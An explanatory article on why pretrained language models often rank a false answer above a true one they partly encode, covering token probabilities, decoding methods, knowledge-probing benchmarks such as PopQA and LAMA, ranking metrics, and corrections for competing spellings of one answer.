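# Why pretrained language models rank false answers first when they contain the facts

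## What it means for a model to hold a fact and still put a false answer first

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A model that has had only this stage is called a base model. Developers then turn it into the kind of assistant most people have used through post-training, first on examples of instructions and good responses, then on people's preferences between responses.

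Base models get many factual questions wrong. Some of these errors occur because the training text lacked the fact. In other cases, the right answer sits a place or two down the model's list of candidates, or moves to the top when someone rewords the question. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, describe this pattern as "low-probability truth" combined with "high-probability falsehood". They tested the base version of Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, on questions from PopQA, a set with many obscure subjects. The model answered correctly 13.05% of the time, but the right answer appeared somewhere in a list of its probable answers 31.60% of the time. Its presence there is weak evidence that the model holds the fact, because a common answer can make the list by luck, but the gap is large enough to be worth investigating.

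### From text to probabilities

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a rare surname may take several.

The network passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Every token in the vocabulary has a list of numbers of its own, as long as the last hidden state. To score a token, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the token's logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

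P(token) = exp(logit of that token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show how logits become probabilities for the word after "So long and thanks for", using a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding 5 to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. A false answer ranks above the true one if its logit is even slightly larger, so the ranking alone does not show how large the difference is.

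The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model might give 0.6 to "Charles" and then 0.9 to "Darwin" (the figures are invented), so "Charles Darwin" gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. "Darwin" alone is the same answer but a different string with its own probability, which makes it harder to rank answers rather than strings.

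All these numbers depend on the model's weights, which pretraining sets by reducing a loss. At each position in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The training program averages these losses over a batch of text, adjusts the weights to lower the average, and moves on to the next batch. As Aboulalaâ points out, no term in this objective refers to the world. A high probability means that a continuation is typical of the text, whether or not it is correct.

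A base model only continues text, so to get an answer from it, a person has to write text whose natural continuation is the answer, such as an unfinished sentence or a question followed by "A:". People often put a few example questions and answers first, so that the model continues with an answer in the same form and not, say, another question. Jurafsky and Martin report that such examples mainly convey the task and the format, and that even examples with wrong answers can improve results. The prompt can change which answer the model ranks first without changing the model's weights.

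### One question, five candidates

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. Take an invented composer, Ilse Marrant, born in Graz, and the prompt "The composer Ilse Marrant was born in". Suppose that every city name is a single token and that a model gives these probabilities, also invented:

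| Rank | Candidate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vienna | 0.34 |
| 2 | Prague | 0.21 |
| 3 | Graz (true) | 0.17 |
| 4 | Salzburg | 0.09 |
| 5 | Linz | 0.05 |

The remaining 0.14 lies scattered over the rest of the vocabulary.

The answer a user sees depends on the decoding method, the rule that picks tokens from the probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so here it prints Vienna every time. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so it prints Graz in 17% of draws. Ten draws have an 84% chance of including Graz at least once, but the user can't tell from them that Graz is correct. Vienna appears twice as often on average, so a user who makes many draws and takes the most common answer will get Vienna.

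Many systems also divide the logits by a number, the temperature, before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, Vienna rises to about 58% and Graz falls to about 14.5%. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Changing the temperature doesn't change their order, so it can't put Graz first.

Beam search is useful when answers run to several tokens. It keeps a fixed number of partial answers, extends each by one token, and retains the most probable results. Greedy decoding follows a single path and, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, is likely to prune good sequences early. Suppose that, for another invented question, "San" gets 0.5 and "Lima" 0.3, and that the most probable token after "San" is "Juan" at 0.4. Greedy decoding prints "San Juan", whose probability is only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A beam of two keeps both openings and finds "Lima" at 0.30.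 The printed answer can therefore differ from the model's top answer, which is one reason Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, decline to infer what a model knows from any single generated answer. Beam search also produces a list of candidates, and researchers summarise where the true answer ranks on such lists with measures like the hit ratio and the mean reciprocal rank.

A model can hold a fact and still put a false answer first even if it is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match frequencies, so answers given 30% are right 30% of the time. If a calibrated model gives its top answer 0.34, as here, that answer should be wrong in about two out of three such cases.

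### Three ways to arrive at Vienna

The model may not contain the fact. Perhaps the training text never mentioned Marrant's birthplace, or mentioned it once and left no trace in the weights, and the list reflects only where composers from that part of Europe tend to come from. Graz can still rank third because it is a sizeable Austrian city, and another made-up composer would get much the same list. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a real case that looks like this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. One would expect scattered guesses if the date had left no trace, though three answers are too few to prove it. Supplying a missing fact requires more training text, a larger model that retains more of it, or a document in the prompt. A better way of choosing among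 the existing candidates would find the right answer only by luck.

Alternatively, the model contains the fact but ranks a false answer above it. The training text did connect Marrant with Graz, but sentences that put composers in Vienna are so much more common that Vienna gets the larger logit. Liu and colleagues give the example of a body of text in which "Brand A shoes are red" occurs a thousand times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model may then link "shoes are" with "red" whatever the brand. A remedy for this kind of error need not add any information. Different wording, a better way of choosing among the candidates, or training that lowers the false answer's rank might bring the truth to the top.

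Researchers disagree about when that training should happen. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue that missing facts should be addressed in pretraining, where developers can enlarge the model or the data, and recall failures in post-training. Liu and colleagues want to repair the ranking before post-training starts because they argue that a post-trained model resists changes to its factual knowledge.

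The training text may also favour the falsehood. If an old encyclopedia gave Vienna as Marrant's birthplace and a hundred websites copied it, while two scholarly articles give Graz, a model that ranks Vienna first has fitted its text well. Kalai and colleagues observe that large bodies of text inevitably contain errors and half-truths, though they also argue that pretraining would produce some errors even from flawless text. Better recall does not help with a copied mistake and may make the model repeat it more reliably. Fixing the mistake requires correcting the text, giving the reliable passages more weight, or training the model on a signal of truth other than frequency.

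The output "Vienna" looks the same in all these cases, and the cases can overlap, since a fact that rarely appears in the training text may also be contradicted by a popular myth. Checking whether the training text favoured the false answer requires searching that text, which developers seldom publish.

### What counts as containing the fact

A claim that a model contains a fact, such as that Marrant was born in Graz, depends on a test, because nobody can read the fact directly from the model's weights. Different tests give different results.

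In an influential 2019 paper, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues proposed treating pretrained models as stores of facts. They turned subject-relation-object triples into fill-in-the-blank (cloze) sentences, such as "Dante was born in ___", and named the collection LAMA. By their definition, a model knew a fact if it filled the blank correctly. The best performer was BERT-large, a pretrained network that fills blanks using the words on both sides and had no post-training. On facts from Wikidata, a public database, it ranked the right object first 32.3% of the time and among its top ten in around 60% of cases.

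Their sample outputs include other true answers ranked below false ones, as the composer's birthplace was. For Joe Cocker's record label, BERT-large ranked EMI, BMG and Universal ahead of Capitol, the recorded answer. The false answers are generally of the right type, as these record labels are, which makes the scores hard to interpret. A baseline that ignored the subject and gave the most common objects for each relation scored 22% on the same facts. Some apparent errors are differences in spelling. For an Australian politician's party, BERT-large ranked "Labour" first and the expected answer, "Labor", fifth.

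Petroni and colleagues described their figures as a lower bound because different wording might retrieve more facts. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tested this by generating alternative prompts automatically. After "DirectX is developed by", BERT gave Intel a probability of about 0.35 and Microsoft, the right answer, 0.11. After "DirectX is created by", with the same weights, BERT ranked Microsoft first, at 0.108 against 0.100 for Intel. Combining better prompts raised the accuracy of BERT-base, the smaller version, from 31.1% to 39.6%.

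Other findings from the period suggested that a model could answer correctly without holding the fact. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) collects evidence that BERT could guess answers from shallow cues in the wording, and that its accuracy dropped steeply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt. By then, researchers could not reliably tell from a right or wrong answer alone whether a model held a fact.

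In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used controlled experiments on synthetic data to separate storing a fact from using it. Models that had stored the facts perfectly still scored virtually 0% when they had to look them up in the inverse direction, whatever the prompt. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked what it should mean for a model to "know" something. They applied five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists. The two professions preferred different definitions. One definition requires a model that knows a fact to also know whatever follows from it. A model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but gives Hamburg for a paraphrase passes the 2019 cloze test but fails this stricter standard.

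In more recent work, Gekhman and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal states. Calderon and colleagues, who study post-trained models, count a fact as encoded if the model usually reproduces it when given the source passage up to the answer. They count it as known only if the model also correctly answers questions about it in several wordings and in both directions.

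These tests can give different results for Marrant's birthplace, even on the same set of weights. The model fails the cloze test. It scores 0.5 on the pairwise measure, using the table's probabilities, because Graz ranks above two of its four alternatives. A probe on the same model might rank Graz above all four and give 1. The table cannot show the result of the encoding test, which needs a different prompt, the passage in which the model would have met the fact during training. A claim that a model contains a fact therefore has to name the test used, and "missing" can only mean that the tests run so far have not detected it.

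## Measuring where the true answer ranks

When a base model answers wrongly, the true answer's rank is a natural first measurement because finding it requires only the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs. The procedure is to collect questions with known answers, put each one into the same prompt template, list the model's most probable answers and look for the true one among them. The choices made at each step can change the result.

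### Choosing the questions and the prompt

Most of the measurements below use PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that Mallen, Asai and colleagues introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They sampled facts of 16 kinds from Wikidata, such as birthplaces, film directors and capitals, and inserted the subjects into templates like "In what city was [subject] born?" Each question comes with the answers Wikidata lists for it and their aliases, so that a model gets credit for giving a correct answer under another name.

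PopQA also records each subject's popularity, measured by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Mallen and colleagues used page views to approximate how often people discuss a subject on the web, because counting mentions in a training corpus takes enormous computation and some developers keep the corpus private. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) supports this approach. Across 22 models, page views had an average Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the probability that a model gave to an entity's name when no question came before it. A Spearman correlation compares two orderings and equals 1 when they match. PopQA has popularity scores for the objects too, and *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) sorts questions by the average of the subject's and object's scores. The object's score helps show whether a true answer made the list merely because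 it is common.

Some of the questions are ambiguous, so a sample is worth reading first. The expected answer to "In what country is Pierre?" is the United States, since Pierre is a city in South Dakota. A post-trained version of GPT-3 answered France, a reasonable guess about a French name. "What genre is Unknown?" refers to a pulp magazine. A model that ranks the expected answer low on such questions may be answering about a different subject.

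Mallen and colleagues prompted their base models with 15 worked examples, one from each relation other than the one in the test question. Liu and colleagues' prompt contains two examples and an instruction to answer in as few words as possible. One of the examples gives "actor" as a person's job, which may raise the rank of "actor" on all 531 questions about people's occupations in their version of PopQA. Drawing the examples from relations other than the one being tested avoids this problem.

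The format should then stay fixed. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) tried up to four formats per question on eight models, six of them base models. For each model, 18 to 45 of the 500 PopQA questions had one format that produced the right answer and another that put a wrong token first.

The model's output also has to begin with the answer. If it starts with "The answer is", the true answer's probability at the first position means little, and a candidate list fills up with ways of starting a sentence. Ruscio and Thompson found that base models often opened this way when the prompt contained no examples. They therefore included three examples and required at least 70% of the fully correct outputs to begin with a token from an accepted answer. The eight models scored between 96.3% and 100%. Because this check covers only correct outputs, it would miss a model that delays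 its answer mainly when it is wrong, so someone using it should also read the openings of some wrong answers.

### Listing and scoring candidates

Liu and colleagues produced their lists of 50 candidates by beam search. In their set-up, the beam size determines both how widely the program searches and how many answers it returns, so a hit ratio at 50 is not comparable with one at 10. A wider beam also makes the true answer more likely to appear by chance.

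Even a wide beam can miss a fairly probable answer. If an answer's first token is improbable, the search may discard it before reaching later tokens that are almost certain. Anyone who has the true answer can check for this by placing it after the prompt and multiplying the model's probabilities for its tokens. If the true answer is missing from the list but its product is higher than a listed candidate's, the search dropped an answer that belonged there.

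All candidates need the same stopping point, such as the end of the line. Otherwise "Graz" competes with "Graz, Austria", and the score of an output that continues into another question includes the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the answer.

The scoring rule matters as much as the search. Suppose that a model gives these invented token probabilities to three possible birthplaces of another invented composer:

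| Candidate | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linz | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bad Ischl | 0.20, 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Mürzzuschlag | 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

Each rule puts a different town first. Liu and colleagues use the product of the n probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of confident errors before and after post-training, uses the geometric mean, the nth root of that product. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) uses the arithmetic mean.

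The two means are forms of length normalisation. They are meant to keep long answers from ranking lower just because their probabilities are products of more numbers below 1, but they overcorrect when the first token of a name makes the rest almost certain. The model in the table gives the first token of "Mürzzuschlag" a low probability, but the two easily predicted tokens at the end raise the name's average. Extra words can also lower an average. Huang and colleagues tested a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, that tended to answer in whole sentences. It made 13 errors with a geometric mean of 0.95 or more, against 186 for the base model, largely because ordinary words in its sentences lowered the averages. With the threshold at 0.80, it made more such errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

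The product of the token probabilities is the better choice for ranking because it is the probability that sampling would produce the exact answer string. If a long name has a low product, the model does write it less often. The product doesn't correct for an answer whose probability is split across several spellings.

Some researchers save effort by ranking only the first token, but its rank doesn't always match whether the full answer is correct. In Ruscio and Thompson's counts for the base model Llama-3.1-8B, the model answered 140 of 500 questions correctly and ranked the expected first token highest on 142, but only 124 questions were in both groups. On 18 questions, the model ranked the expected token highest but then gave a wrong answer. On another 16, it answered correctly but started with a different token because it used another accepted name.

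The last step is to find the true answer on the list, and the result depends on the matching rule. Mallen and colleagues accept an output if any part of it exactly matches a listed answer. Ruscio and Thompson first strip punctuation and articles, then require an alias of at least two characters that begins and ends at word boundaries. An earlier version of their matcher accepted empty answers, among other faults, and correcting it changed the labels of 10 to 16 of the 500 outputs per model. A loose rule causes more errors on a list of 50 answers, because each question has 50 chances for a false match.

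### Turning ranks into scores

Four numbers summarise the results. For a list of k candidates, let r be the position of the first correct one.

- Accuracy is the share of questions where r is 1.
- The hit ratio, HR@k, is the share of questions with a correct answer anywhere on the list.
- The mean reciprocal rank, MRR@k, is the average of 1/r, counting 0 where the list has no correct answer.
- Prob@k is the average probability of the correct answer, taken only over questions where it is on the list.

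In an example with four questions and a list of 50 answers for each, the true answer ranks first, third and tenth on three lists and is missing from the fourth. Accuracy is 1/4 = 0.25, HR@50 is 3/4 = 0.75, and MRR@50 is (1 + 1/3 + 1/10 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.358. With lists of five, the tenth-ranked answer drops out, so HR@5 is 0.50 and MRR@5 is 0.333.

MRR mostly reflects the top of the list. An answer that moves from second to first place adds 0.5 to the sum, while one that climbs from fiftieth to tenth adds only 0.08.

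Prob@k can mislead because it averages only over questions whose true answer is in the model's top k, and that set changes as the model does. Suppose the true answers to three of four questions are in the top 50, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.01, which gives a Prob@50 of 0.17. If the model improves and the fourth answer enters the top 50 at 0.001, Prob@50 falls to about 0.13. Prob@k should therefore always appear next to the hit ratio.

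### Results for base models

Liu and colleagues measured these scores on several base models before training them further. They used three sets of questions. The first has 12,518 questions from PopQA, left after they removed subjects with more than one recorded answer. The second has 16,390 drawn from Wikidata, and the third, EntityQuestions, has about 175,000. All scores in the table are percentages, with lists of 50. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of wrong answers for which the true answer was on the list.

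| Base model | Questions | Accuracy | HR | MRR | Prob | Wrong, but truth listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | PopQA | 13.05 | 31.60 | 15.17 | 12.38 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 16.32 | 37.06 | 18.60 | 18.60 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | PopQA | 19.41 | 41.57 | 21.90 | 20.10 | 27.5 |
| Llama3-8B | PopQA | 23.66 | 48.69 | 26.35 | 23.10 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Wikidata | 20.65 | 66.96 | 31.49 | 4.44 | 58.4 |
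| Qwen3-8B | Wikidata | 23.96 | 70.43 | 34.81 | 5.51 | 61.1 |
| Llama3-8B | Wikidata | 27.60 | 74.14 | 38.43 | 7.54 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | EntityQuestions | 16.39 | 44.53 | 20.49 | 7.88 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | EntityQuestions | 21.45 | 51.97 | 25.66 | 8.90 | 38.9 |

The last column shows the share of a model's errors where the correct answer was among its 50 candidates. It is the hit ratio minus the accuracy, divided by the error rate. For Qwen3-4B on PopQA, that is (31.60 − 13.05) ÷ (100 − 13.05), or 21.3%, so about four in five of its errors had no correct answer among the candidates. In the Qwen3 family, larger models answer more questions correctly, and the correct answer is also among the candidates for a larger share of the questions they get wrong.

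The MRR shows roughly how far down those answers are. For Qwen3-4B on PopQA, answers that were listed but not first contributed 15.17 − 13.05 = 2.12 points to the MRR and made up 18.55% of the questions. Their average reciprocal rank was therefore about 0.11, which corresponds to ninth place, so no more than a fifth of them can have been in second place. The other models give similar results on PopQA. On the Wikidata questions, the same calculation gives about fourth place. A remedy that only reconsidered the top two candidates would help with few of the PopQA errors.

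These calculations assume that accuracy is the share of questions for which a correct answer ranks first on the same list, but some of the paper's other results contradict this. Under that definition, accuracy could never exceed the MRR, because every correct first answer adds 1 to the sum of reciprocal ranks. Accuracy is higher than the MRR in four PopQA results for models that Liu and colleagues had trained further. After one kind of training, Llama3-8B has an accuracy of 33.83%, an MRR of 22.64% and a hit ratio of 32.63%. Its accuracy even exceeds the share of questions with a correct answer anywhere on the list, so the accuracy must come from a different output or a different matching rule.

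None of the base-model rows breaks the rule, but the mismatch may affect them too. The hit ratio and the MRR come from the same lists, and without using accuracy, they give a range for the share of wrong answers where the true answer is listed. For Qwen3-4B on PopQA, that range is 20% to 32%. On the Wikidata questions, it is 52% to 67%. The broad finding still holds, but the single percentages in the last column are less certain than they look.

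Some figures also appear to have been copied by mistake. The Prob value for Qwen3-8B on PopQA is identical to its MRR, and a separate comparison labelled PopQA repeats the EntityQuestions figures for the two smaller Qwen3 models.

### What a hit proves

A hit means that the true answer is on the list, but it doesn't show that the model connects the answer with the subject. Liu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the question "What is Yungay the capital of?" The correct answer, "Yungay Province", ranked 29th, with a probability of about 5.6 × 10⁻³³. They conclude that the model retains a latent memory of the correct answer.

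The example is weak evidence for that. The answer repeats a word of the question, so a model that has learned nothing about Yungay could produce it by copying the name and adding a common word for a territory. The reported probability is also strangely low. Qwen3 has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so picking six tokens uniformly at random would produce a given six-token string with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³². That is over ten times the reported figure, and "Yungay Province" is probably shorter than six tokens. One possible explanation is that the score includes text the model wrote after the answer, which would make it a poor measure of the answer itself.

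More generally, a model can score a hit without containing the fact when a relation has few possible answers. A list of 50 colours, for example, would include almost any colour that a question could ask for. In the Wikidata set, 11,969 of the 16,390 questions (73%) ask for a colour, a shape, a material or an industry. This could explain much of why Qwen3-4B's hit ratio is 67% there but 32% on PopQA, even if the model doesn't contain a larger share of the Wikidata facts.

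PopQA also has this problem. Mallen and colleagues found that when a relation had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for colours. Accuracy on questions about countries was high and did not rise with the subject's popularity, which suggests that the models were guessing from the subjects' names. Some names in EntityQuestions contain the answer. For example, the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce is Marseille.

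A control with swapped subjects can estimate how many hits come from such guessing. The steps are:

1. Take a question whose true answer is on the list, such as the birthplace of Ilse Marrant, the invented composer from Graz.
2. Replace Marrant with other composers who were not born in Graz, and leave the prompt, beam size and scoring rule as they were.
3. Count how many of the new lists contain Graz.
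4. Repeat this for all questions, including those without a hit, and subtract the average rate from the original hit ratio.

Graz's presence on Marrant's list is almost no evidence that the model knows about her if Graz is also on 18 of 20 lists for other composers, but it is stronger evidence if Graz is on only one of them. The substitutes should resemble the original subject in popularity and in the apparent origin of their names, since a German-sounding name alone may lead the model to list Austrian cities. Answers that repeat part of the question need separate treatment, because swapping the subject also removes the word that the model could have copied. "Yungay Province" would be missing from another town's list whether or not the model knew anything about Yungay.

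Liu and colleagues do not report such a control. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, ran a related test that compares probabilities instead of presence on a list. One part of their measure, KaRR, is

KaRR for the subject = P(answer given subject and relation) ÷ average of P(answer given another subject and the same relation)

A value of 1 means naming the subject made no difference. If a model gives Graz a probability of 0.17 for Marrant and an average of 0.16 for other composers, the ratio is about 1.06. If the average is 0.02, the ratio is 8.5. The ratio can also detect a fact whose answer is common enough to be on every list, which a count of hits would miss. The other part of KaRR compares the answer's probability under the right relation with its average under other relations. The full score is the geometric mean of the two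 parts.

Dong and colleagues applied KaRR to 20 models, both base and fine-tuned. They also used 410 facts to compare several measures with people's judgements of what models knew. KaRR correlated with those judgements at 0.43 on Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between orderings. A measure based on whether the truth was among the top ten answers correlated at only 0.08, too weak to distinguish from chance. These are older models, and a top-ten test differs from Liu and colleagues' beam search, but the result gives reason to distrust hit ratios that lack a control.

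### Where the truth ranks in confident errors

Huang and colleagues looked at a narrower group of errors, in which the wrong answer had a geometric-mean probability of at least 0.95. For each error, they recorded where the true answer's first token ranked in the entire vocabulary, using the highest-ranked variant when spacing or capitalisation allowed several. They compared PopQA with TriviaQA, whose questions were written by trivia enthusiasts and mostly concern better-known subjects.

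| Post-trained model | Questions | Errors | True token in top 5 | Below the top 100 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 180 | 46.1% | 8.3% | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 320 | 20.9% | 34.7% | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 190 | 55.8% | 6.3% | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 310 | 28.1% | 19.0% | 16 |

The paper does not label these rows as post-trained, but the error counts imply that they are. Each model contributes 500 errors here, while the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B supplied only 97 and 50 confident errors for a related analysis.

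Huang and colleagues give only one comparable figure for base models. The true answer's first token ranked first in 4.1% of confident errors, compared with 3.8% for post-trained models. The answer can still be wrong in these cases because different names may begin with the same token. The 4.1% would be four cases if it refers to the 97 errors from Mistral-7B, but that count is uncertain because a breakdown by question set gives 63.

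Confident errors are rare in base models. In the main comparison, the base version of Mistral-7B made 97 confident errors and 10,525 less confident ones. The median ranks in the table therefore cannot represent a base model's ordinary errors.

These ranks are not comparable with the beam-search ranks either, because they order single tokens, many of which are not answers. In Mistral-7B's confident errors, 27% of the tokens in second to fifth place were punctuation or fragments of one or two characters. A true token in sixth place may therefore have only two or three possible answers above it. It may also be much less probable than the top token. In Mistral-7B, the top token's logit was on average 9.79 higher than the true token's, a gap that makes the top token about 18,000 times as probable.

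## Adding up the different spellings of one answer

The rankings so far treated every string as a separate candidate. If several strings express the same answer, it can have the most probability in total and still lose, because greedy decoding compares single tokens. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, give an example in which the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives these probabilities to the first token of its answer:

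| First token | Fits the correct answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mos | no | 0.312 |
| Saint | yes | 0.244 |
| C | yes | 0.131 |
| St | yes | 0.115 |

Each of the three correct openings is less probable than "Mos" (0.312), presumably the start of "Moscow", but together they add up to 0.490. The paper gives the correct answer's total as 0.501, and the other 0.011 probably comes from accepted openings that the example leaves out. "C" could begin many other names, but "Saint" and "St" alone add up to 0.359, which is still more than "Mos". A fair comparison would add up the false answer's spellings too, but that could not change the result here, because all other answers together have at most 0.499.

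### A correction from multiple-choice tests

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They studied multiple-choice questions, which list only one wording of each answer. One question asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is right but not an option, and so score "whirlpool bath" below "puddle".

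Their correction divides each option's probability by its probability without the question:

score = P(answer given the question) ÷ P(answer given a neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt is a short string that suits the task, such as "? the answer is:". An unusual wording is improbable after both prompts, so dividing one probability by the other cancels much of its disadvantage.

The correction doesn't add up spellings, and it can promote a false answer just because it is rare. In the invented example of the composer born in Graz, the model gave Vienna 0.34, Graz 0.17 and Linz 0.05. If the neutral prompt gives them 0.20, 0.04 and 0.01, their scores are 1.7, 4.25 and 5. Graz now ranks above Vienna, but Linz ranks first.

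Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on the base models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in eight sizes. It was the best method or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the test sets, depending on the model's size. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But it lowered accuracy on the easier half of another science test from 73.5% to 63.3%, possibly because many of that test's right answers are stock phrases.

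Whether competition between wordings caused the gains is less clear. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing a set of cause-and-effect questions, so that the model scored the same string after two different openings and no wordings could compete. If competition had been lowering accuracy, accuracy without the correction should have risen. It rose for four of the eight model sizes and fell for three, including the largest, which went from 85.2% to 83.6%. With the correction, that model had scored 89.2% on the original questions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the original phrasing was more natural, but the correction may also help for reasons unrelated to competing wordings.

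Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, work out when competition can change the answer. They add up the probability on the listed options and treat the remainder as the most that unlisted synonyms could have taken. If the remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, competition can't have changed the answer. For example, with 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 on "puddle", only 0.10 remains, and adding all of it to "puddle" would raise that option to 0.45.

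Wiegreffe and colleagues then tried to remove the competition between spellings by showing the options in the prompt. With one worked example and lettered options, the total probability on the options came close to 100% in all six models, but accuracy did not always improve. In two of the three base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT-30B, more probability on the options went with lower accuracy, with Spearman correlations between −0.42 and −0.91 across three test sets. In two instruction-tuned models, the correlations were between 0.86 and 1. Showing the options mostly helps a model identify the acceptable strings, not pick the right one. For base models, Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend leaving the options out and applying a correction like Holtzman's.

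The correction is still used for some tests. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating base models, compared it with three other scoring rules on 15 such models and kept it for the three of ten tests whose answers tend to contain unexpected wording. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to the same three tests.

### Concept mass

An open question has no list of options, so Yeom and colleagues add up the spellings directly. They call the total semantic probability mass, or concept mass for short:

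concept mass = sum of P(token given the question), over every token that begins an accepted name of the true answer

The question sets typically list 5 to 20 accepted names per question. Yeom and colleagues write each name in six ways, varying the capitals and the leading space, and keep the first token of each version. This usually leaves 12 to 20 different tokens.

They measured concept mass in the base and instruction-tuned versions of nine Qwen and Llama models, 18 in all, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions, by greedy decoding. An output counted as an error if it matched no accepted name. They called an error with a concept mass of at least 0.2 a commitment failure, meaning the model had put substantial probability on the right answer but still given a wrong one.

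Between 16% and 47% of the tuned models' errors passed this threshold, and the share rose with model size. The base models' rates, which appear only in the paper's appendices, are broadly similar to the tuned models' rates for the five pairs in the table below, but far lower for three of the smaller Qwen models. The table gives percentages of all errors, some calculated from the paper's counts. It separates errors whose first token was wrong from those that began with an accepted first token and then diverged.

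| Model | Version | Concept mass of 0.2 or more | Wrong first token | Right start, then diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | base | 18.4 | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | tuned | 15.7 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | base | 26.7 | 3.6 | 23.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | tuned | 28.1 | 7.6 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | 26.7 | 5.5 | 21.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | tuned | 32.6 | 8.8 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | base | 39.5 | 11.2 | 28.3 |
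| Llama-3.1-70B | tuned | 47.0 | 10.2 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | base | 41.8 | 6.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | tuned | 40.7 | 6.0 | 34.7 |

Among the Llama models, the share rises with size in both the base and tuned versions. The difference between versions depends on the threshold. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share at 0.1 is 56% in the base model and 54% in the tuned model. At 0.4, it is 20% in the base model and 37% in the tuned model, so the tuned model's errors more often come with a very high concept mass.

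The table leaves out the four Qwen3.5 models. Their tuned versions have rates of 16% to 32%, and their base versions have rates of 15%, 1%, 2% and 0.4%. The base rates are a poor measure of what the models contain, because the base models tended to start with blank lines. In two of them, blank lines took 93% to 99% of the probability at the first position, leaving hardly any for an answer. The base models answered at most 3% of the questions correctly.

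### When the first token is wrong

Only errors with a wrong first token can resemble the Saint Basil example. For these, Yeom and colleagues report how much of the concept mass belongs to its most probable token, and how large the wrong token's probability is relative to the whole concept mass. These are the medians:

| Model | Top token's share, base | Top token's share, tuned | Wrong token ÷ concept mass, base | Wrong token ÷ concept mass, tuned |
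|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
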